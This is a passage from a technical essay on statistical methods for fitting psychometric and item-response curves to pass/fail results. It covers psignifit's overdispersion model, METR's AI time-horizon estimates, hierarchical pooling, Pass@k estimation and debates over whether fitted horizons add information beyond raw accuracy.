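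The program infers η from how far the blocks lie from the curve. If they scatter more than binomial variation would explain, the posterior shifts towards larger values of η, and the interval for the threshold widens. Schütt and colleagues say that roughly ten or more blocks are necessary to estimate η, so A's five blocks would provide little information about it.

The psignifit 4 toolbox calculates the posterior at every point of a grid instead of sampling with a Markov chain, so the user doesn't have to tune a chain or check that it has converged. It starts with a coarse grid, discards the regions with almost no probability, and then covers the rest more finely.

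In simulations with η at 0.2, the 95% intervals contained the true threshold and width (the range of levels over which most of the curve's rise occurs) 92% to 97% of the time. With η at 0.5, coverage for the threshold fell to around 80% when the trials came in blocks, because the default prior assigns low probability to such large values. Schütt and colleagues regard 0.5 as extreme. They also ran psignifit 4 on 540 real records from contrast experiments, and none of the records for which they compared it with its predecessor had an η above 0.35. The predecessor, which used the bootstrap, crashed on 51 of the 540, while psignifit 4 fitted them all. η was practically zero for the 293 records that had shown no sign of a poor fit, so the extra parameter did not widen intervals unnecessarily.

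The remedy can miss a change in the subject's threshold. If a subject improves steadily and the analyst merges early and late trials at each level into one block, the merged pass rates may still fit a curve closely, and the program will then estimate little overdispersion.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known fitted curves for AI systems are METR's. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. METR has since expanded the set to about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest tasks take a skilled person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. A system typically attempts each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

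METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times skilled people took when they succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

Raw proportions would suit this collection poorly because so few tasks share a level and because the systems differ so widely in capability. Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). Tasks that were informative about one would be useless for the other. The curves put both on a scale of minutes and hours, which lets METR plot a trend over six years.

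For each system, METR fits

p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the task's length, p is the probability of success, and h and β are the two numbers to estimate. This is the curve from A's example with log t as the level and log h as the threshold. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two increases the difficulty as much as going from one hour to two. With a slope of 1, each doubling of the length halves the odds of success.

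Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). A system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

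The fit differs from A's in one respect. METR maximises a weighted log-likelihood:

Σ w · [S · log p + (1 − S) · log(1 − p)]

S is the system's success rate on a task, and the weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the family. Each task in a family of sixteen therefore has a quarter of the weight of a task with no relatives, and the whole family counts as much as four such tasks. Without the weights, a large family of near-duplicates could dominate the curve. (Until March 2026 the fit also included a penalty on steep slopes.)

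Similarity between tasks in the same family also affects the interval. Nguyen and Fithian point out that an unweighted logistic fit treats all attempts as independent, which is certainly wrong, although the fitted curve may still be sound. METR's bootstrap doesn't rely on that assumption. It resamples the real results, whereas the parametric bootstrap for A simulates new ones. It picks families at random, with repeats allowed, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts at each chosen task, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The resulting interval is wide because it includes uncertainty about which tasks happened to be in the collection. One METR estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

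Much of that uncertainty is common to all the systems. If the four-hour tasks happen to be easy, every system's estimated horizon is too long. Comparisons between systems are therefore somewhat more precise than the individual intervals suggest, and Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any one system's horizon.

### One slope for both horizons

The formula for the 80% horizon contains only h and β, both fitted to all the tasks, long and short. METR acknowledges that the 80% horizon is therefore not fully independent of the 50% horizon. Two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of the curve separately, so a system that improves on tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

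Suppose Subject A had passed one of the ten trials at level 5 and every other result had stayed the same. Adding a success on such a hard task makes the fitted curve less steep, and its slope falls from 2.09 to 1.66. The 50% threshold rises from 3.20 to 3.31, as it should after a better performance. But the 80% threshold drops from 2.54 to 2.47, even though A did no worse on any task.

METR says a more flexible curve, constrained to fall as tasks get longer, would be better for this purpose, but gives several reasons for not using one. It added the 80% horizon mainly as a check on the 50% results, and it wanted a method that readers could easily understand. Reproducing its results already takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly for the bootstrap, and a more complicated curve would take longer. The number of tasks is the hardest limitation to remove, and METR thinks it can support at most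 a couple of extra parameters.

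## The case for pooling subjects and tasks in one model

Fitting a separate curve to each subject, such as an AI system, ignores how the other subjects did on the same tasks. This wastes information, because subjects of the same kind usually have similar slopes, lapse rates and, to some extent, thresholds. Many analyses also count repeated attempts at one task as independent evidence, which makes their results look more precise than they are. A hierarchical model, which estimates all subjects and tasks together, can correct both problems.

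### How partial pooling works

Suppose a separate fit gives a subject a threshold of y with standard error s. Suppose also that true thresholds vary between subjects around a group mean μ, with standard deviation t. The analyst then has two guesses at this subject's threshold. The subject's own estimate has an error variance of s², and the group mean, used as a guess, has an error variance of t². If both errors are roughly normal, the best combination weights each guess by the inverse of its variance:

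estimate = (y/s² + μ/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

Multiplying the top and bottom by s²t² gives a simpler form:

estimate = w · y + (1 − w) · μ, where w = t² / (t² + s²)

Suppose a subject has an estimate of 5 in a group with a mean of 3 and t = 1. If s is 1, then w is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 4. If more trials reduce s to 0.25, w rises to 0.94 and the pooled estimate is about 4.9. If the subjects are identical (t = 0), they all get the group mean, but as the differences between them grow, t increases and each pooled estimate moves closer to the subject's own.

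When the same formula moved A's threshold from 3.20 to about 3.1, the mean and spread came from earlier subjects. A hierarchical model estimates the mean and spread from the subjects being analyzed. Suppose five subjects have separate estimates of 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2, each with a standard error of 1. Their mean is 3 and their variance is 2. Sampling error accounts for about 1 of that variance, which leaves 1 for real differences between subjects, so t = 1 and w = 0.5. The pooled estimates are 4, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.5.

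If the analyst knew the group mean and spread exactly, pooling would reduce the average squared error from s² to w · s², here halving it. With only five subjects, the estimate of the spread is rough, so the real gain would be smaller. A Bayesian hierarchical model accounts for this uncertainty by averaging over the plausible values of μ and t, which need their own priors.

### Separate and hierarchical fits on the same data

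Balestrucci and colleagues compared separate and hierarchical fits on one simulated and one real dataset. In the simulation, ten observers judged which of two stimuli lasted longer, with 160 trials at each of nine durations. Each observer had a guess rate and a lapse rate between 0 and 5%. The true 50% thresholds averaged 74.6, and the true just noticeable difference (JND) was 7.7. The JND is half the distance between the 25% and 75% points, so a larger JND means a shallower curve.

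In the real experiment, nine people felt a moving surface and judged whether it was faster or slower than a reference, with and without a masking vibration. Each person did 560 trials. The table shows 95% intervals for the group.

| Fit | Estimates guesses and lapses? | JND, simulated data (true value 7.7) | Threshold, touch data without vibration (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | No | Too high (p = 0.001) | 8.57 (7.71 to 9.42) |
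| Separate | Yes | No significant error (p = 0.37) | 8.18 (6.89 to 9.48) |
| Hierarchical, non-Bayesian | No | 9.5 to 11.9 | 8.57 (8.33 to 8.85) |
| Hierarchical, Bayesian | No | 9.4 to 12.3 | 8.55 (8.17 to 8.93) |
| Hierarchical, Bayesian | Yes | 7.2 to 8.2 | 8.38 (7.88 to 8.87) |

All five fits estimated the simulated threshold accurately. The errors in the JND came from leaving out guesses and lapses, whether or not the fit pooled the observers. So the simulation is evidence for including lapses but provides almost no evidence for pooling. Each observer did 1,440 trials, so pooling could hardly have helped. By a rough calculation, the standard error of each threshold was about 0.6, while the thresholds varied with a standard deviation of about 12, which puts w above 0.99.

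On the touch data, the hierarchical intervals for the threshold are much narrower than the interval from the usual alternative, which is to fit each person separately and run a t-test on the estimates. Balestrucci and colleagues criticise that method because it ignores how uncertain each estimate is. This can cause serious errors when some people have far fewer trials than others. Here everyone did the same number, and the scatter of the nine separate estimates already reflects sampling error as well as real differences, so pooling alone shouldn't cut the interval to less than a third of its width. Part of the explanation may be that the hierarchical fits estimate the threshold of the group's average curve, whereas the separate fits estimate the average of nine thresholds. The true value is unknown, so the narrower interval isn't necessarily better.

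Pooling had a clearer benefit when the fit included guess and lapse rates. With these parameters, the bootstrap for the separate fits failed to converge, and the intervals for individual slopes were too wide to plot. The hierarchical fit with the same parameters gave usable intervals for everyone. However, its interval for the effect of vibration on the slope included zero (−0.096 to 0.028), while the other four fits showed an effect. Balestrucci and colleagues concluded that this dataset did not need guess and lapse rates.

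They recommend separate fits for exploratory work and small pilot studies, and hierarchical models when data are ample. The formula gives pooling the most influence when each subject has few trials, but a pilot study often has few subjects as well, and three or four people are not enough to estimate how much people differ.

### Sharing the slope or the lapse rate

An analyst can pool some parameters and leave others free. When one person takes part in several conditions, Palamedes by default fits a separate threshold and slope for each condition but one lapse rate for all of them, on the assumption that lapses don't depend on the stimulus. With several observers, the software also fits a distribution for each parameter across people.

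METR found good evidence for sharing the slope. It removed each family of similar tasks in turn, fitted curves to the remaining tasks, and used them to predict each system's results on the missing family. Of about a dozen methods, a logistic curve with one slope for all systems and a separate 50% horizon for each gave the best predictions. METR had first tried pulling each system's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. The best w in the formula is therefore close to zero, because the slopes differ very little compared with the error in estimating them.

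This is stronger evidence than a narrower interval because it comes from real results that were not used in the fits. Sharing the slope also changes the estimates. Judging from METR's figures, it lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8 and raises its 80% horizon from about 1 hour 10 minutes to about 1 hour 35 minutes.

### Ten attempts at one task are not ten tasks

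Pooling over tasks addresses a different problem. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats a system's runs on a task as independent only given that task's success probability. Across a collection of tasks that probability varies, so a system that passes one attempt at a task is more likely to pass the next attempt at it.

The effect can be extreme. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for hierarchical Bayesian analysis of AI evaluations, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In one of its datasets, four systems at various levels of reasoning effort each made about ten attempts at every task in GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. On most tasks, the attempts either all passed or all failed.

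If a system makes ten attempts at each of 165 such tasks and passes half of the attempts, an analyst who counts 1,650 independent trials gets a standard error of 1.2 points for the pass rate. But if the system passes either all or none of its attempts at each task, the nine extra attempts per task add no information, and the standard error is 3.9 points. In general, the variance is the binomial variance multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) · ρ, the same factor as in the psignifit model of drifting performance. Here m is the number of attempts per task, and ρ, which replaces η², is the correlation between two attempts at the same task. In one of its alternative fits, METR assumed a ρ of 0.1 for the variation that task length doesn't explain. Even with that modest value, eight attempts at a task provide less information than five independent ones.

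The correction depends on the question. If an analyst only wants to know how often a system passes these 165 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the variance is 1 − ρ times the binomial figure. In the all-or-nothing example, ρ is 1 and the standard error is zero, because one attempt at each task shows whether the system always passes or always fails it. The standard error of 3.9 points applies to claims about tasks of this kind in general, and most capability claims are general in this way.

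Luettgau and colleagues fitted a binomial and a beta-binomial model to the GAIA results. Both gave each task its own difficulty. The beta-binomial model also let a system's success rate on a task differ from what its general ability and the task's difficulty would predict. It fitted better according to WAIC, which estimates how well a model would predict new data. They recommend the beta-binomial model for tests of AI agents generally.

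Their other demonstrations make a weaker case for pooling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and the hierarchical model estimated pass rates of 47% and 84%. They warn that the raw standard errors are much narrower than the model's 95% intervals and could encourage overconfidence, but one standard error on each side gives only about a 68% interval. For coding, the ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50% and the hierarchical one is 44% to 49%. With over a thousand questions in each group, w is close to 1 and pooling barely changes the results.

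The overall score did change. Combining all the questions gives about 78% because most are reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model gives a score midway between the coding and reasoning scores. Averaging the two pass rates would give a similar result, as with A's five levels earlier.

Luettgau and colleagues expect the largest benefits when an evaluation has fewer than about twenty data points. Evaluations that small may become common, because a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars in computing, according to UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a summary of the framework for general readers. The partial-pooling formula supports the expectation, but the demonstrations don't test it, because they use real systems whose true pass rates nobody knows.

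### Estimating Pass@k from a few attempts

Some quantities, such as Pass@k for large k, are out of reach without a model of how tasks differ. The standard estimate of Pass@k for a task with c passes in n attempts is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of the possible sets of k attempts from the n that contain no pass. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the estimate exists only if n is at least k, so ten attempts per task are too few to compute it for Pass@100. Bowyer and colleagues say that an interval for Pass@k over a whole set of questions needs a hierarchical model, and they did not see how to construct an equivalent from the normal approximation.

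*Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues) uses the results on all the tasks to estimate the distribution of success probabilities, then uses it as the prior for each task. The paper tests this method on three sets of coding problems.

The distribution of success probabilities across a collection of tasks can change the estimate for a single task. Suppose the distribution is Beta(1, 4), which has a mean of 20%, and a system fails all ten attempts at one task. The posterior for that task is Beta(1, 14), which gives an 88% chance (100/114) of at least one pass in the next 100 attempts, whereas using the raw proportion would give zero.

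Now suppose that half of the tasks are impossible for the system and the other half follow the Beta distribution. Ten failures are much more likely on an impossible task, so the probability that this task is possible falls to 22%, and the chance of at least one pass in 100 attempts falls from 88% to 19%. Statisticians call the extra group of impossible tasks zero inflation. Verine and colleagues found that modeling this group explicitly was particularly informative when many tasks had success rates near zero.

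### Typical tasks and random tasks

METR's curve has a related weakness, because it gives every task of the same length the same predicted success rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses item response theory to let tasks of equal length differ. The model for a system attempting a task is

P(pass) = σ(a · (ability − difficulty)), with the same function σ as in METR's curve

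Each task has its own difficulty and its own discrimination, a, which measures how sharply it separates strong systems from weak ones. In METR's curve, each system has its own slope instead. A task's difficulty is the sum of a term that rises with the logarithm of its length and a random amount that length doesn't explain. The model estimates the abilities, the difficulties and the size of that random amount together, which partially pools the tasks by pulling each difficulty estimate towards what is normal for the task's length.

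The unexplained part was large. One standard deviation of it is equivalent to multiplying or dividing the task's length by 4.7. A one-hour task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard as a typical task of nearly five hours, and one that is two standard deviations harder is as hard as a typical task of about 22 hours.

An "80% horizon" can therefore mean two things. It can be the length at which a system has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which its average pass rate across all tasks of that length is 80%. The second horizon is shorter because hard tasks lower the average pass rate more than easy tasks raise it.

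The earlier system, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1, passes a typical 15-minute task 80% of the time. Its chance falls 34 points, to 46%, on a 15-minute task one standard deviation harder than normal, but rises only 15 points, to 95%, on one that is one standard deviation easier. Averaged over the range of difficulty, its success rate on 15-minute tasks is therefore 73%, and the average reaches 80% only for tasks of about 8.6 minutes. At 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

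For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post estimated an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for random ones. METR's published figure was roughly 15 minutes. The post argued that this figure was for typical tasks and therefore overstated capability at 80% by about a factor of ten.

Variation in difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the unexplained difficulty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 4.7, it can shorten an 80% horizon by at most a factor of about 3.7, however steep the underlying curve. The reported gap is a factor of 26. Something else in the model must contribute, perhaps the variation in discrimination, since even a strong system sometimes fails a task with low discrimination.

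### Kwa's and Barry's replies

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper, replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task definition. Near one hour, for example, METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of about that length, hard or easy. This mixture of difficulties makes the fitted curve shallower, which already lowers the 80% horizon. METR never calculates an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot estimate a typical-task horizon. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the post's estimates were about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR's was 42 minutes. Kwa did not know why the 5-minute figure was so low.

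The post's author accepted that METR's figure was not for typical tasks, but doubted that it was for a random task either, because METR does not explicitly average over the differences between tasks.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian version of the time horizon. He agreed that the random-task definition is right and had used it himself. But his 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, while the post's were far shorter. His 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, and most of the differences were within the uncertainty. Barry guessed that the post had mistaken noise in the task lengths for real variation in difficulty by treating experts' guesses at those lengths like measured times. The post's author found this plausible.

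So two hierarchical models of largely the same data, estimating the same quantity, differ from METR's estimate in opposite directions. A simpler calculation can help decide between them, because the random-task success rate at a given length is the average result on tasks of about that length. METR fitted the results of Claude Opus 4.6 with local regression, which estimates that average without assuming an S-shaped curve. Working back from METR's noise-corrected figures gives an 80% horizon of a little under 1 hour 10 minutes for this fit, almost the same as for the logistic curve. That supports Kwa's reply, at least for this system, and counts against a tenfold overstatement.

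The dispute affects the trend less. If growth is exponential, the post's joint model gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimate.

### Which tasks are in the collection

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Its collection has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, so the kind of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly affects the results. METR's intervals, which often extend by a factor of two in both directions, already reflect this.

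About 15% of the tasks are public. When METR left them out, the 50% horizons of most systems changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The fall came mostly from a few research-engineering tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench. METR's collection includes five RE-Bench tasks, all public. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0–50% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 passed 86–100%. Training on the public tasks might produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Most RE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems, and Opus 4.6 also does well on other problems of that kind. METR therefore suspects that the fall mainly shows how much a few tasks can change one system's estimate.

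Pooling would only partly solve this. A hierarchical model can treat the tasks as a sample from a larger population and widen the interval accordingly, much as METR's bootstrap does. But an item response model with a single ability for each system assumes that a system good at one kind of task is good at the others, and Opus 4.6 was unusually good at one kind. No model can estimate performance on kinds of work the collection doesn't contain.

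### Should other subjects affect the estimate?

The main objection to pooling is that it makes a subject's estimate depend on who else took the test. The subject whose own estimate was 5, with a standard error of 1, got a pooled estimate of 4 in a group with a mean of 3. In a group with a mean of 7 and the same spread, the same record would give 6. This is hard to defend for an exam or a licence, since a candidate could fail because the other candidates were weak.

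Pooling reduces the average error over the group but can increase it for unusual members. If the subject's true threshold is 5, then over many repetitions of the test the separate estimates average 5 and the pooled estimates average 4. With these numbers, pooling lowers the expected squared error for the roughly 92% of subjects whose true thresholds are within about 1.7 of the group mean, and raises it for the rest. In AI safety the unusual subject is often the one that matters, because a decision about a new system may depend on whether it is far more capable than its predecessors. If it is, pooling it with them pulls its estimate down.

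One response is to pool towards a trend instead of a fixed average. In the LessWrong model, expected ability depends on a system's release date, so the estimate for a new system is pulled towards the trend's prediction for that date. This removes most of the bias if the new system is on the trend, but a sudden jump in capability would still look smaller than it was.

A fully joint model also has a practical drawback, because every new system would slightly revise all the earlier estimates. METR fits each system independently, so adding one to its chart leaves the others' published horizons unchanged. Sharing only the slope is a reasonable compromise, since each system's 50% horizon then depends mainly on its own results. Its 80% horizon would depend more on the other systems, because the shared slope sets the distance between the two horizons.

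## What a fitted curve adds to the number of passes

If all subjects share one slope and take the same trials, a fitted threshold contains no information about a subject beyond the number of passes. The threshold has different units, but it ranks subjects in the same order. A curve adds something only when one of those conditions fails, or when someone wants more than a ranking.

### Why only the total matters

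Suppose the analyst knows the slope β, which is the same for everyone, and there is no guessing or lapsing. A subject with threshold α then passes a trial at level x with odds

p / (1 − p) = e^(β(α − x))

With y equal to 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, each trial's factor in the likelihood is (1 − p) · e^(βy(α − x)). Multiplying over all the trials gives

L(α) = [Π (1 − p)] · e^(βαk) · e^(−βs)

where k is the number of passes and s is the sum of the levels of the passed trials. The first factor depends on α and on the levels in the test, but not on the subject's results. The last factor depends on the results but not on α, so it has no effect on which threshold is most likely. Only the middle factor links the results to the threshold, and the only result in it is k. Statisticians call k a sufficient statistic for α.

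The most likely threshold α is the one at which the curve predicts exactly k passes, the number observed. Raising α raises the chance of passing at every level, so more passes always give a higher estimated threshold. This also holds with a prior, if the prior is the same for every subject.

With a common slope, passing a hard task raises the estimated threshold no more than passing an easy one. If two subjects attempt the same tasks and pass 27 each, the one who passed more of the hard tasks must also have failed more of the easy ones. These differences cancel exactly, so both subjects get the same estimate.

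The table converts passes into thresholds for subject A's test.

| Passes out of 50 | Threshold if the slope is 2.09 | Threshold if the slope is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 27 | 3.20 | 3.26 |
| 40 | 4.55 | 5.18 |
| 45 | 5.18 | 6.33 |
| 49 | 6.13 | 8.55 |

Both columns put subjects in the same order but space them differently. With a slope of 2.09, two extra passes in the middle of the range raise the threshold by 0.2, while four extra passes near the top raise it by almost a full level. Averages and ordinary correlations depend on this spacing, so they can differ between the two measures even though the order of subjects can't change. Inglis and Gilmore's skewed Weber fractions were an example.

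In *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026), one AI system writes out an expression and another has to recover it. The paper fits a Rasch model, which is a logistic model with one slope for all questions, to the results of 16 systems. The rankings by fitted skill and by raw accuracy had a correlation of 1.00 for recovering expressions and 0.96 for writing them. The paper concludes that simple averages summarise ability faithfully. However, if all the systems faced the same pairings, a Rasch model must rank them in the same order as raw accuracy, even if it describes them poorly, which limits what the comparison can prove. Including the fitted difficulties did reduce the average prediction error (log loss) for individual results from 0.44 to 0.38.

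### Subject B

Subject B takes the same test as A and also passes 27 trials, but B's results hardly depend on difficulty.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's passes | 10 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 27 |
| B's passes | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 27 |

With a common slope, A and B must have the same threshold. With separate slopes they don't:

| Fit | Slope | 50% threshold | 80% threshold |
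|---|---|---|---|
| A, own slope | 2.09 | 3.20 | 2.54 |
| B, own slope | 0.29 | 3.58 | −1.23 |
| A and B, one slope fitted to both | 0.80 | 3.26 | 1.53 |

When the slope is unknown, the factor e^(−βs) also affects the fit because it contains β. The fit then uses both k and s from each record. It can distinguish A from B because s, the sum of the levels of the passed trials, is 54 for A and 74 for B.

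B's 50% threshold is higher because 27 passes is slightly more than half. A curve with its 50% threshold at level 3, the middle of the test, predicts 25 passes whatever its slope, so both thresholds would have been 3.00 if both subjects had passed 25 trials. To predict two more passes, a steep curve has to move only 0.2 levels, but a shallow one has to move almost 0.6.

B's 80% threshold means very little. B did not reach 80% at any level tested, so the curve has to extrapolate to tasks more than two levels easier than the easiest in the test. An approximate 95% interval for B's slope runs from −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, and a curve with zero slope would have no threshold.

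Still, the difference between A and B is real. Their two records together are about 1,900 times more probable with separate slopes than with a common one. The common slope also gives B an 80% threshold of 1.53, although B passed only 70% of the trials at level 1. The total of 27 doesn't show this difference, but the pass rates at each level do, even without a fitted curve.

Some real records look like B's. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that trend puts the 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis and suggests that a plain percentage may be more informative for them.

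### Do AI systems differ in slope?

The evidence from METR's tasks favours a shared slope, which gave the best predictions when METR held out families of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 228 tasks, 26 systems and a different way of splitting the data. The shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and they kept it in both of the improved models they proposed. Their result is a useful check on the method, but it isn't independent evidence, because they used METR's data.

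Another METR analysis is consistent with this. METR tried to correct for errors in its task lengths by adding more error, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction cut the 50% horizon by 36% (to 7 hours 38 minutes) with a separate slope and by 6% (to 7 hours 51 minutes) with the shared slope. Most of the gap between the two methods may therefore have come from noise in the task lengths. METR warns that the correction is very uncertain.

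These results show that estimating each AI system's slope separately adds more error than it removes, at least with about 230 tasks. A system as unusual as B would be an exception. The results don't prove that all systems have the same slope.

If all systems share a slope, a separate 80% horizon is redundant. Each system's 80% horizon is then the same fraction of its 50% horizon, about 19% in METR's fit, so the two horizons rank systems identically. The 50% horizon also becomes a rescaled weighted pass rate, so the two measures give the same ranking if all systems attempt the same tasks. The proof is the same as for unweighted pass rates, except that METR's task weights make the sufficient statistic a weighted total of success rates.

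Slopes can also differ between tasks. If task i has slope aᵢ, the sufficient statistic is the sum of aᵢ over the passed tasks, so a pass counts for more on a task that sharply separates strong subjects from weak ones. Suppose three tasks have slopes of 2, 1 and 0.5. A subject who passes only the first scores 2, while one who passes the other two scores 1.5 and gets a lower ability estimate despite more passes. *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) found such reversals among online workers who judged whether sentences contradicted each other.

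Whether those extra slopes are worth estimating depends on the amount of data. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) found that, on a collection of language-model benchmarks, adding a slope for each question, or a slope and a guess rate, did not improve on the Rasch model. The paper suggests that this was because it had too few test takers.

### Can accuracy alone give a time horizon?

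Critics of METR's chart have argued that a time horizon may add little to plain accuracy. One of them reproduced the exponential trend using only each system's overall accuracy, the task lengths and a single assumed slope, without any data on which tasks each system had passed.

METR has used nearly the same method. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. METR therefore assumed the average slope from its own tasks, at which each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. It then searched for the horizon at which the curve's predicted average score matched the published score. This is the condition from the proof, with the score in place of k.

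On METR's original tasks, horizons estimated from the overall score alone were usually within 25% of those estimated from the full data, and always within a factor of two. METR attributes most of the difference to the task weights, which the overall-score estimates ignored. So the critics are largely right about these tasks.

The shortcut is less reliable when the assumed slope is wrong. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, success falls much more steeply with length than METR assumed. The shortcut therefore gave o4-mini, which scored high, a much longer horizon than earlier systems, when its horizon was only somewhat longer. Similarly, in the table of thresholds above, the two slopes give almost the same threshold at 27 passes, but at 45 passes the shallower slope's threshold is more than a level higher. METR also warns of large errors when a system's horizon is far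 from the benchmark's median task length.

A reply to the critics replaced the logistic curve with local regression to estimate the success rate at each length. Its intervals included every length at which the data could not rule out a 50% success rate. They were somewhat wider because local regression ignores tasks of very different lengths, but the overall trend was similar. This method fits Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the horizon, which is based on the average success rate at each length and doesn't involve a logistic curve.

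*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reached a similar result on mathematical programming problems. It compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human solving time. The two curves ranked AI systems in nearly the same order and gave horizons of roughly the same size.

The reply shows that the logistic curve did not create the trend, but not that horizons contain much information that accuracy lacks, so both sides can be right. The horizon mainly adds a unit, hours of human time. METR's tasks span about 16 doublings of length. If the tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about six percentage points to the pass rate, and steady gains in accuracy would appear as exponential growth in hours. Whether hours are the better unit depends on how well human time measures difficulty for AI systems,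 which can't be determined by refitting the curve.

### Ability as an area

A curve can also be summarised without choosing a success rate. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales of difficulty, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to "5 or above". For each of 15 AI systems and each scale, they fitted a logistic curve to the pass rates at each level and defined the system's ability as the area under the curve.

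If a subject passes every task below level 4.3 and fails every task above it, the region under the curve is a rectangle of height 1 and width 4.3. Its area is therefore 4.3, the same as the 50% threshold. If the curve slopes instead, the area gained above the threshold balances the area lost below it, provided the curve starts near 100% at level 0.

Zhou and colleagues usually interpret ability as the 50% threshold, but they give two reasons for defining it as the area. Later users could measure the area without fitting a logistic curve. The area is also never negative, whereas a weak system's 50% threshold can be, and a negative ability makes no sense on a scale where zero means no demand. For example, a system with a 50% threshold of −1 and a slope of 1 has an area of 0.31.

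For a logistic curve, the area above level 0 is

α + ln(1 + e^(−αβ)) / β

The second term is the difference between the area and the 50% threshold. For A it is less than 0.001, so the area is 3.20. B's curve starts at only 74% and falls slowly, which makes the second term 1.06 and the area 4.64. By this measure B is much more able than A, despite the same number of passes. But nearly 1.8 of B's 4.64 comes from levels above 5, which B never attempted. Zhou and colleagues limit such tails by adding an artificial pass rate of zero at level 20 and giving it half the total weight in the fit.

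They also argue that ability, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of nearly 3,800 science-knowledge questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Ability stays the same mainly because each difficulty level with enough questions gets equal weight, however many questions it has. A simple average of the levels' pass rates would be just as stable.

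### Where the pass count falls short

A curve is most useful when subjects take different tests, as when A's separate results on easy and hard levels gave nearly the same threshold. Subjects can also end up with different tests by accident. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested AI systems on 820 problems and gave partial credit instead of scoring pass or fail. Across 47 combinations of system and reasoning effort, fitted ability and the raw average correlated at about 0.99. But at its highest effort setting, GPT-5.4 returned no usable answer in 2.3% of attempts for technical reasons. Scoring these as zero put that setting below the next one down, while the fitted model treated them as missing and put it above.

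Dropping the failed attempts would only partly correct the raw average, because these failures are more common on hard problems and the remaining problems would be too easy on average. The fitted model adjusts for that because it includes each problem's difficulty. It also corrects for differences in leniency, of up to 8.2 points, among the AI judges that scored the answers. An analyst still has to decide whether a truncated answer is a technical fault or a failure by the system.

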